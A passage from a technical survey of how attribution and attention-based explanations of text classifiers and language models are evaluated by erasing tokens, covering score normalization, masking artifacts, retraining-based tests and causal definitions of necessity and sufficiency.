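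Removing one member of a pair changes nothing in the OR model, so even the best ranking gains nothing from its first removal, whereas in the AND model it does as much damage as removing both. As a result, the *worst* ranking for the AND model scores 0.65 on comprehensiveness, higher than the 0.60 of the best ranking for the OR model.

The OR model also shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can require different rankings (this follows from the same arithmetic but is not in the paper). The output stays high if one input from each pair is kept, so the best rankings for sufficiency put $x_1$ or $x_2$ first and $x_3$ or $x_4$ second. Lowering the output requires removing both members of a pair, so the best rankings for comprehensiveness start with $x_1$ and $x_2$ together. A ranking with the best possible sufficiency scores only 0.325 or 0.425 on comprehensiveness, and 0.325 is the lowest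 possible score. For a text with a lot of repeated evidence, there may be no ranking that does well on both scores. In the linear models, the same ranking is best for both.

### Rescaling by the best and worst orders

Edin and colleagues' remedy is to report where a score lies between the lowest and highest AOPC possible for that model and text:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

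This is the form in the paper's algorithm. The printed equation subtracts the upper limit in the numerator instead, which would give values from −1 to 0. After normalization, the correct rankings for both linear models score 1 on comprehensiveness. A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.40 for the spread-out linear model and 1 for the OR model. For sufficiency, the best normalized score is 0.

Finding the limits takes the most computation. The tokens of a 12-token text can be removed in 479 million orders, but the output depends only on which tokens are missing, so 4,096 runs of the model are enough. For a text of a hundred tokens, there are too many orders to try and too many subsets to run. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up orders one token at a time. At each step it extends every partial order it has kept by each of the remaining tokens, adds up the falls so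 far, and keeps only the $B$ orders with the highest totals. A second search keeps the lowest totals to find the lower limit.

A narrow beam can miss the best order when tokens interact. With $B=1$ on the OR model, all four possible first removals tie at zero. If the search starts with $x_3$, it takes $x_4$ next because that gives an immediate drop of 0.3, and it ends with an AOPC of 0.40 instead of 0.60. Edin and colleagues therefore double the beam size until the limits stop changing. A beam size of 5 was enough for four of their five datasets, but AG News needed 1,000. They suspect its classifiers depend on combinations of words but have not confirmed this. If the beam misses the true limits, the range it finds is too narrow, and a good ranking can score above 1.

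The search takes on the order of $BN^2$ runs. With BERT and a beam of 5, it took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for one of 512. The search for the upper limit also produces a removal order that scores close to 1 by construction, so Zhou and Shah's challenge to ranking tokens by attention or gradients applies to this score too.

On Yelp reviews of at most 12 words, which are short enough to search exhaustively, the upper limit on comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for an IMDB-trained classifier based on RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, and around 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. A raw comprehensiveness of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT classifier.

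Edin and colleagues ranked models and explanation methods by their raw scores and again by their normalized scores, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rankings agreed. A value of 1 means that normalization left the order unchanged.

| Dataset (longer texts) | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
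| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization usually changes the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods. The exception is sufficiency on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where the ranking of the models did not change. The figures for models on SNLI and AG News are coarse because each comparison involves only three models.

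Rescaling mostly preserves the ranking of methods. On a single text, all methods share the same model and limits, so rescaling can't reverse the order of any two. Their order can change only in the average over many texts, because texts with a narrow range count for more after rescaling. Raw scores are therefore reasonable for comparing how well attention and gradients explain one classifier, but a poor basis for claiming that one classifier is easier to explain than another. Edin and colleagues say eleven studies at leading venues have made such claims from raw scores. They suspect that decision-flip counts have the same weakness, since a model that relies on few words changes its decision after fewer removals.

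Edin and colleagues tested eight methods, including attention weights from the final layer. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best method was DecompX, which follows each token's contribution through all the layers and components of a transformer. Its normalized comprehensiveness was 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. All the other methods also did worse on that RoBERTa model. A low maximum score can't explain these results, because normalization corrects for it. The researchers think that the model may break assumptions the methods share, such as that features are independent.

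### The scores on large language models

For a model that predicts the next token, researchers often measure the fall in the logarithm of a token's probability. A fall from 0.02 to 0.002 then counts as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.08, which is useful when the correct token has many plausible rivals. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) zeroed the top 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens in six language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. On passages whose last word depends on distant context, removing random tokens from Llama 3.2 1B changed the log-probability of the correct word by −0.26 on average, which is equivalent to multiplying its probability by 0.77. Removing the tokens with the highest product of gradient and embedding changed it by −1.28, equivalent to multiplying by 0.28. The paper's own best gradient methods reached −1.32, so all these methods differ much less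 from one another than from random removal.

Attention appears in two other recent comparisons, and in both it does relatively better on sufficiency. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested three attention-based rankings on Llama 2 13B with prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". The paper's own method, which splits every internal vector into contributions from the input tokens, had much higher comprehensiveness than the attention and gradient methods. On sufficiency all the methods were close, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead. However, the paper scores the absolute change in probability, so a removal that raises the probability of the model's answer counts as much as one that lowers it by the same amount.

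Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in "soft" versions of the two scores. These versions keep each token with a probability equal to its importance score, rather than removing a fixed share of tokens, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. On IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and last-layer attention kept 17. Random scores also got a better soft sufficiency than attention, 0.132 against 0.052, where higher is better.

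Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $m$ is the number of tokens. Repeating the test for $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes the results. When the amount of text was equalized, attention beat random scores on sufficiency in all ten combinations of two models and five datasets.

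Attention beat random scores on comprehensiveness in seven of the ten combinations. The averages are close, at 0.768 for attention and 0.779 for random scores with one model, and 0.507 and 0.499 with the other. The first pair is misleading because the corrected score can exceed 1 and a single dataset of yes-or-no questions dominates the average. Without that dataset, attention averages 0.57 and random scores 0.50. Attention therefore carries some information about which tokens these models need, though less than one would infer from its sufficiency scores alone.

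In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models and scored LIME and a Shapley-value method before and after. They conclude that pruning tends to make explanations less faithful. For Mistral 7B on difficult science questions, removing 16 layers lowered LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.278 to 0.148, but it also lowered sufficiency from 0.141 to 0.091, which is an improvement. For Llama 3 8B on the sentiment of tweets, both scores rose, with comprehensiveness increasing from 0.016 to 0.272, while accuracy dropped from 52 to 35 percent.

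When both scores move in the same direction, a likely explanation is that the model's output has become more or less sensitive to missing words in general. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that a fall in the model's confidence lowers both scores. Each pruned model has its own limits on these scores, so we can't tell from the raw scores alone whether LIME became worse at explaining it.

Normalization doesn't show whether removal is the right standard for judging explanations. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have no known correct explanation to check against. They created cases where the correct explanation is known. For example, they confirmed that a model would answer "Newport" when asked where Newport County football club has its headquarters,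 then gave it a passage that said Ankara. If the model then answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so a good explanation should highlight that passage.

Across five language models, ordinary attention and integrated gradients did poorly in most of these settings. With two passages, attention tended to favor the earlier one, while integrated gradients and leave-one-out favored the later one. The best method, MechLight, takes its highlights from the attention heads that matter most for using the context. Attention weights can therefore locate the source of an answer if someone first identifies which heads to read.

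## What takes the place of a removed token

Erasure tests run the classifier on an input with something missing, whether they count decision flips or average the fall in probability. The training data of a classifier trained on whole film reviews probably never included the phrase "a of time", or a review in which every third word is a mask token. Researchers call text that differs in kind from the training data an out-of-distribution input. Training fits the classifier's outputs to ordinary reviews and puts little constraint on its outputs for damaged ones, so the output may change because the input is odd rather than because evidence is gone.

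In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be for images. They replaced a random 90 percent of each photograph with a constant value, and a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. New classifiers trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels still held most of the information the task requires, so the original classifier failed mainly because it had never seen such photographs.

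Erasing at the attention layer and rescaling the remaining weights reduces the problem. But after many erasures, the output layer receives an average of only the lowest-weighted items, which may be unlike anything it received in training.

### Decisions that survive almost any removal

An odd input can also leave the output unchanged. Feng and colleagues showed this with input reduction, which repeatedly removes the *least* important word as long as the model gives the same answer. They added a beam search to find even shorter inputs by trying several of the least important words at each step.

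Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", their question-answering model correctly picks the phrase "Colorado Springs experiments" from a paragraph, with 0.78 confidence. When input reduction shortens the question to "did", the model picks the same phrase and its confidence rises to 0.91.

This was typical. Reduced questions averaged 2.3 words on both SQuAD, the reading task in this example, and VQA, a set of questions about images. On SNLI, where the model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, the second sentence shrank to an average of 1.5 words. The SQuAD paragraphs, VQA images and first sentences in SNLI stayed intact.

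To test whether the shortened inputs still made sense, Feng and colleagues took 200 inputs per task that the model had answered correctly. The inputs were chosen and shortened so that the model was right on all of them before and after reduction, but crowd workers got some wrong.

| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.40 | 27.66 |
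| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 |

Workers preferred the reduced input to a randomly shortened one of equal length in only 42 to 62 percent of comparisons.

When a decision stays the same after words are removed, experimenters often infer that those words did not matter. By that reasoning, "did" was the only word in the Tesla question that mattered. Its sufficiency score would be 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, and since low scores are good, "did" would count as an excellent explanation.

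This result could mean that the model ignores the question and picks the likeliest phrase in the paragraph, in which case the test has correctly exposed a bad model. Or the model may use the whole question when it makes sense, but fall back on the same phrase when it doesn't, because it was never trained to lower its confidence on nonsense. Asking a different sensible question about the same paragraph would help to separate the two explanations, since a model that ignores questions would give the same answer again. Without such a check, an unchanged decision shows that the remaining words are enough to produce the answer, but not that they produced the answer to the full question.

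Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence and tried to correct it by training the models further, rewarding them for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers when the input was reduced. The average reduced question on SQuAD grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, while accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed (77.4 before, 78.0 after). Changing how a model treats fragments can therefore double the number of words that appear necessary in a test, with little change in the model's accuracy on ordinary questions.

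Language models can also produce much the same output after a large part of the prompt is deleted. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) took prompts from ordinary text, averaging 39 tokens, and found that an average of 24 could be removed without changing the model's continuation. The most removable tokens were function words and punctuation. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts that contain worked examples by an average of 65.3 percent of their characters while preserving the content of the output. The reduction was 85.8 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and 51.7 percent for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model may need less of the prompt, or it may be better at inferring the original text from a fragment. Deletion alone can't distinguish these explanations.

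### Five replacement rules compared

If the damage depends on what replaces the removed token, some replacement rules should do less damage than others. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five such rules in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*.

| Rule | What happens to a removed token |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | It stays in the text, but no position can attend to it |
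| Mask token | A special token takes its place |
| Slice out | It disappears and the text closes up |
| Zero vector | A vector of zeros replaces its embedding |
| Marginalize | The classifier's outputs are combined over plausible words that a language model proposes |

They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on SNLI and on SST-2, a two-class set of film-review sentences. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens and measured accuracy. Every replacement rule removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy between rules came from the replacement.

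The attention mask and the mask token lowered accuracy the least. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best replacement rule by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 points for RoBERTa. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens did. This makes sense because these models learned to fill in masked words during pretraining, so mask tokens are more familiar to them than zero vectors.

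Marginalizing gave the lowest accuracy, often by more than 10 points, although it produces the most natural text. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar an input is to the model, but it may be a poor proxy here. If "terrible" is removed from "a terrible film", a language model may well replace it with "great". The new text is ordinary, but it contains evidence for the opposite class. The low accuracy could therefore reflect the replacement words as much as any unfamiliarity in the input.

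*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) found that the choice of rule made less difference. The study kept only the words that human annotators had marked and either deleted or masked the rest. Sufficiency scores were similar under both rules for four small transformers, including two that were never trained to fill in masks and so received a random embedding instead. This suggests that the choice has little effect on averages over a dataset, but scores for individual texts can still differ, and both rules could distort the output in the same direction.

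### Why the random seed gets into the scores

Hase and colleagues think the usual objection to unfamiliar inputs needs a better argument. Hooker and colleagues say that without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the inputs no longer resembled the training data. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained model there is no ambiguity, because the experimenter replaced some features and the replacement changed the prediction. They add that a model trained on such altered inputs would be a different model.

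The reply is right that the replacement caused the change, but replacing "waste" with a mask both removes a word and adds a mask. We can't tell from a single new output how much each contributed, and a person looking at a heatmap wants to know the effect of removing the word.

Their own argument is that a classifier's output for an input unlike its training data depends largely on the random seed and on choices such as the strength of regularization. Suppose someone trains a classifier on single words from a sentiment dictionary and then scores each word by replacing it with a mask token. Every score compares the word's output with the output for a lone mask, which never appeared in the training data, so the seed and those choices affect every score.

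Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first gives the mask alone 0.90 and the second gives it 0.20. The score for "superb", which is the drop in probability when the word is masked, is 0.05 in the first run and 0.75 in the second, although both runs learned the same thing about the word. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned because people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data, but part of it reflects something else. The same problem affects comprehensiveness, sufficiency and any other score computed from the altered text.

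### Training on reduced inputs

Hase and colleagues train the classifier on altered texts so that it is familiar with them. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but it rose by as much as 22.9 points on reduced texts, and the differences between the replacement rules almost vanished.

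This training also gives the scores a clearer meaning. With random removals, the usual classification loss is lowest when the output for a reduced text equals

$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{the words that remain})$$

This is a general property of the loss, provided that training succeeds. A leave-one-out score then measures how much support the label loses when one word becomes unknown, instead of comparing a meaningful probability with an arbitrary one.

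The scores changed a great deal. The table shows the comprehensiveness that random search reached, in percentage points. For each text, the search tried many random sets of words and kept the set whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. The search had the same computing budget for both kinds of model.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training on reduced inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.36 | 84.63 |
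| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Medical trials (Evidence Inference) | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 35.29 | 22.19 |

The largest fall, on BoolQ, is 24.16 points. Hase and colleagues explain that when a model has never learned to handle inputs with words removed, it is easier to find a set of words whose removal sends its confidence to 0. High comprehensiveness on an ordinary model may therefore partly reflect how well a search exploits the model's erratic behavior on such inputs.

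Another possible reason for the fall is that training a model to predict labels from a twentieth of a text strongly favors using every available clue, so the model may depend less on any one group of words. If so, some of the difference between the columns is a real difference between two models, which the experiment can't separate from the effect of removing an artifact.

Training on reduced inputs can also change which explanation method scores best. On ordinary SNLI models, LIME had a worse sufficiency score (20.0, where lower is better) than Anchors (11.9), a method that searches for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction. On the models trained with reduced inputs, LIME did better, at 27.1 against 31.0 for Anchors. So comparing two methods on one classifier avoids the problem of different limits on the score, but odd inputs can still affect the result.

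### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues would retrain the model after the removal instead. Their procedure, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute importance scores for every training and test input.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of each input with an uninformative value.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test set, and compare it with the accuracy after random removal.

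If the highest-scored parts were the informative ones, the new classifiers should do worse than classifiers trained after random removal. On three large image datasets, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking.

The new classifiers have been trained on the altered inputs, but they aren't the classifier that the scores were supposed to explain, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *GANMEX* (2020) states that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, while removal without retraining measures a particular model.

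A small example shows how far apart these can be. Let $z$ be a signal and $\eta$ be noise, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and let the label be positive when $z > 0$. A model receives three inputs:

$$x_1 = 0.1z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = 0.2z + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

Suppose the trained model computes $x_2 - x_3 = 0.2z$, which always gives the right label. If an experimenter sets $x_3$ to zero, the noise no longer cancels and accuracy drops to about 56 percent. A model retrained without $x_3$ can use $x_2 - x_1 = 0.1z$ instead, which is also always right. ROAR therefore rates $x_3$ as unimportant because the data can be classified without it, even though the original model relies on it.

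Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on artificial data with the same structure, in which 16 features shared noise and only four contained the signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when the 12 features without signal were removed first, and they count this as an error of the test. But a linear model can use those 12 features to cancel the noise, as the example does with $x_3$, so accuracy may have fallen because the trained model relied on them.

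Repeated evidence causes another difficulty. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." After "great" is masked, a retrained model can learn the sentiment from "liked", so accuracy stays high even if the original ranking was perfect. The paper's recursive version of the test masks a tenth of the tokens, retrains the model, recomputes the importance scores with that model, and then masks the next tenth. Once "great" is masked, a good importance measure should rank "liked" near the top.

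They summarize the result as a ratio of two areas, expressed as a percentage. The numerator is the area between the performance curves for random masking and masking by importance. The denominator is the area between the random-masking curve and the performance on fully masked text. A score of 0 means that masking by importance did no more damage than random masking, and 100 means that its first step already did as much damage as masking everything. The table gives the average scores for the kind of LSTM classifier that Jain and Wallace used.

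| Task | Attention | Gradient length | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |

Attention does far better here than in the tests that delete words until the decision flips. It had a higher average than gradient length on all eight datasets in the study, although some of the differences are within the margin of error. Madsen and colleagues conclude that attention can be faithful, depending on the task and the model.

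Two features of the test reduce the conflict with the earlier results. First, the scores compared with attention were unsigned, so they lacked the main advantage that gradients have over attention when the goal is to flip the decision by removing as few tokens as possible. Second, because the test involves retraining, it measures where the information about the label is rather than what one classifier used. Madsen and colleagues say that the test evaluates an architecture, not a specific trained model.

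Masking can also leak the label. If the experimenter follows importance scores and masks "bad" in negative reviews but not in positive ones, a retrained model can learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. Performance then rises as more words are masked. According to Madsen and colleagues, this can make an importance method look worse than it is, but never better.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a ranking can get a better ROAR score without containing more information about the model. In their example, the input is two coin flips, and the label is the result of the first. An importance map marks one of the flips as important, depending on the model, and ROAR removes that flip. When the map marks the second flip, the retrained model can still predict the label from the first. Replacing every map with one that always marks the first flip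 gives the best possible ROAR score, because the retrained model can never recover the label, but the map no longer depends on the model.

They also blurred importance maps for images, an operation that can't add information about the model. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, apparently because removing pixels according to a blurred map takes out solid patches instead of scattered pixels. The coin-flip argument also applies to text. A ranking that put words from a sentiment dictionary first would probably do well on film reviews, whatever classifier it was meant to explain.

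### Masks that a model has learned to handle

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, aim to test the same model that people will use, without giving it odd inputs or retraining it for every ranking. Like Hase and colleagues, they train on reduced texts, but they cover every degree of removal. They leave half of each training batch whole. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent and mask that share of the tokens at random.

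Training with masks did not lower the performance of RoBERTa classifiers on ordinary text across 16 datasets, although it took roughly twice as long and sometimes failed to converge on artificial reasoning tasks. A text made only of masks carries no information except its length, so a classifier that handles masks properly should do about as well on such texts as always guessing the most common class. The classifiers trained with masks met this standard, but ordinary classifiers did worse, which is clear evidence that they behave erratically on masked text.

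A model trained on randomly masked texts may not handle texts whose masks are placed by an importance ranking. Madsen and colleagues therefore used a statistical test to compare the model's internal vectors for the two kinds of text. Only the models trained with masks consistently passed. Passing doesn't prove that the inputs resemble the training data, because the test can only find evidence that they differ.

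They then masked the top-ranked tokens step by step, recomputing the scores each time. On SST-2, masking by leave-one-out score lowered performance by an average of 51.6 points more than random masking did. For gradient length, the difference was 12.2 points. Discarding the signs of the leave-one-out scores reduced their advantage to 16.6 points, so most of it came from distinguishing words that supported the class from words that opposed it. They did not test attention.

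Leave-one-out has some advantage here because it uses the same masks as the test. Madsen and colleagues argue that training with masks makes such methods more faithful, but they don't compare the results with ordinary models because they consider the test invalid on those. The approach also can't assess a classifier already trained in the usual way.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build masks into the first stage of training. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore masked tokens in text with anywhere from none to all of its tokens masked, so it learns to treat a mask as giving no information at that position. They require a faithful removal score to meet two conditions. Validity means that the experimenter uses only alterations that training covered, and agreement means that the scores predict what an alteration does to the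 output. Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

Training can make masks familiar to a model, but a mask still means "unknown word" rather than "no word", and the context may reveal what the word was. In "a complete [mask] of time", the other words make "waste" easy to guess. A model that handles masks well may infer it and keep its output, so "waste" gets a low score even if the model relied on it in the full text.

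### Testing a model as it is

Many models can't be retrained, because retraining costs too much or the developer gives access only to the outputs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the outputs instead. They observe that masking often pushes predictions towards one class. A classifier of brain scans, for example, drifts towards "healthy" as irrelevant parts of the image are blacked out, even though the tumor is still visible.

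Their correction takes the model's raw class scores $z$ for a masked input and replaces them with

$$Wz + b$$

The correction uses a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$, chosen so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the intact input as often as possible. It works best when a separate correction is fitted for each share of masked features. In tests on medical images, tables and exam questions (using Llama 3.1 8B for the exam questions), the correction often reduced the bias from masking more than retraining did.

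The correction has limits in erasure tests. In a two-class model, it often only stretches and shifts the log-odds, which can change which removals flip the decision but not how the words rank by leave-one-out score. It is also designed to restore the original prediction, even for texts that have lost the evidence for it, so some of the flips it prevents may be genuine.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) leave the model unchanged and vary the replacement rule. They keep the highest-ranked fifth of the tokens and either delete the rest or replace them with words from other texts, excluding words that strongly suggest a label. They then do the same with 50 random sets of tokens of equal size and report the share of random sets that the ranking beats. Because the random sets leave equally damaged texts, the comparison cancels part of the effect of odd inputs.

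In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. When only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are kept, the probability is 0.72 if the other words are deleted and 0.61 if they are replaced with filler words. The ranking beats 92 percent of random sets under one rule and 68 percent under the other.

For seven language models on four datasets, attention's results usually changed little depending on whether tokens were deleted or replaced with filler words. The median gap on short texts was 1.7 points. But in 5 of 28 cases, the choice moved attention across Basu and Chakraborty's threshold for positive evidence, which is beating 55 percent of random sets. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention beat 86.4 percent of random sets with deletion and 42.6 percent with filler words. Gradients stayed near 83 percent under both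 rules, so attention scored higher than gradients with deletion but lower with filler words.

Deletion tends to give higher figures on short texts, while replacing tokens with filler words usually gives higher ones on IMDB reviews, probably because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves little that resembles a review. However, filler words may still carry evidence for a class. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty.

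They contrast this with *F-Fidelity* (2024), which fine-tunes the model on altered inputs before testing explanations. They argue that this shows whether an explanation would be faithful if the model understood such inputs, but someone auditing a deployed model needs to know whether the explanation is faithful to the model in use.

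## What a flip, or the lack of one, shows about cause

If a replacement rule works perfectly, so that the output changes only because information is missing, an erasure test shows which removals flip the decision. Whether the highlighted words caused the decision also depends on what "cause" means. The word has several meanings, and each requires a different removal.

### Necessary, sufficient and jointly necessary

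Lawyers use a simple test: A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives it a formal version. An event $X = x$ is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and there is some other value $x'$ such that setting $X$ to $x'$ prevents the outcome. For one classifier and one text, this leads to three definitions:

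- A word is *necessary* if removing it and keeping the rest flips the decision.
- A set of words is *sufficient* if keeping it and removing the rest preserves the decision.
- A set of words is *jointly necessary* if removing all of it flips the decision, but removing only part of it does not.

Leave-one-out and zeroing a single weight test whether one word or item is necessary for the decision. Sufficiency scores test whether a set of items is enough to produce it. Erasing items in order until the decision flips produces a set that contains a jointly necessary subset, usually along with items that made no difference.

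Two small cases show how much these properties can differ. In the table, 1 means that the classifier chooses "positive". The last column gives a score, to which each word adds 0.5.

| Words that remain | $x_1$ or $x_2$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Half from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "or" column could describe a review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful". Removing either word alone changes nothing, so the two single-removal effects add up to 0, even though removing both flips the decision. The "and" column could describe "not bad", which is praise only when both words are present. Removing either word flips the decision, so the effects add up to 2, twice the effect of removing both. The single effects add up to the effect of removing both only in the last column. In the earlier formula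 for two words, the interaction $\gamma$ is −1 for "or" and +1 for "and".

Philosophers and computer scientists agree about such tables but disagree about where to use the word "cause". Their usual example is a forest fire after a lightning strike and a dropped match. If the fire needed both, each is a cause under every version of the definition that Halpern compares. If either was enough, each is still a cause under the older versions, but under Halpern's new version only the pair is a cause and each event is part of one. *What caused what?* (2017) comes close to the reverse, treating the pair as the cause when the fire needed both and either event alone as the cause when one was enough. Reporting which removals flip the decision is therefore clearer than saying only that a word did or did not cause it.

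### When nothing flips

Zeroing the top sentence's weight left about nine in ten decisions unchanged in the hierarchical recurrent models. Serrano and Smith suggest that a question about sports may signal its topic in a few sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. If three of its six sentences do so, removing one or two of them leaves the decision unchanged, and removing all three flips it. No single sentence is necessary, even though each is sufficient. The heatmap could therefore highlight a good reason for the decision and still fail the single-weight test.

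The result would look the same if the heatmap had highlighted an irrelevant sentence. Keeping only the highlighted sentence would help tell the two cases apart, provided the classifier doesn't choose "sports" for almost any sentence. Tutek and Šnajder did something similar with words by putting all the attention on one item. The average probability of the predicted class was 0.89 on AG News, which suggests that many single items there are sufficient.

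A general rule explains why repeated evidence makes flips rare. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines graded versions of both properties. Let $f_S(x)$ be the average output when the words in $S$ stay and random values replace the rest, and let $f_\emptyset$ be the average when random values replace everything. Then $S$ is sufficient if

$$|f(x) - f_S(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

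and necessary if removing it brings the output within $\varepsilon$ of $f_\emptyset$. Suppose a necessary set and a sufficient set had no word in common. Removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient one intact. If that set stays sufficient when other words surround it, the output would have to be close to both $f(x)$ and $f_\emptyset$, which is impossible when $\varepsilon$ is less than half the distance between them. A necessary set must therefore include at least one word from every such sufficient set. The more separate reasons a text contains, the more words an experimenter has to remove.

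If erasing a token doesn't flip the classifier's output, that shows only that the token wasn't necessary for the output. To conclude that the token played no part, one also has to assume that nothing left in the text could take its place.

A replacement may even start working only after the removal. Halpern describes two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though it would have broken without her. Halpern's definition correctly counts her throw as a cause by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Given that fact, the bottle would not have broken if Suzy had not thrown.

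Rescaling attention weights can create the same situation. Suppose "awful" has a weight of 0.98, "dreadful" has a weight of 0.02, and each carries evidence of −2 (invented numbers). The weighted sum is −2, and the probability of "negative" is 0.88. Erasing "awful" raises the weight of "dreadful" to 1, so the sum is still −2 and the output does not change. If "dreadful" kept its original weight of 0.02, the sum would be −0.04 and the probability would fall to 0.51. Serrano and Smith have good reason to rescale, but here rescaling hides the effect of an item that supplied 98 percent of the evidence.

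*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the same pattern in language models, where some attention heads take over after an experimenter disables others. Mueller also gives a reason not to exaggerate the problem of redundancy. When several parts of a network contribute to the same output, their effects often add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference.

In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several parts were active together and any one was enough. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, have since found connections that behave this way in GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, when it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They tested each connection between the model's components by replacing its value with the value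 from an altered sentence and, separately, by running the altered sentence and restoring the original value. Replacement finds every connection in an "and" group, where all are needed, but can miss connections in an "or" group, where any one is enough. Restoration does the opposite, so comparing the results sorts the connections into types.

They then removed one or two connections into the same component. For "and" connections, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For additive connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one. Removing one "or" connection had little effect, though this partly follows from how they had sorted the connections.

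The table of subsets shows why restoration helps. Adding either word to a text with neither changes the output in the "or" column but not in the "and" column. For this reason, Mueller recommends changing components in both directions. For a text classifier, the equivalent is adding highlighted words to an otherwise empty text as well as removing them from the full one.

### When something flips

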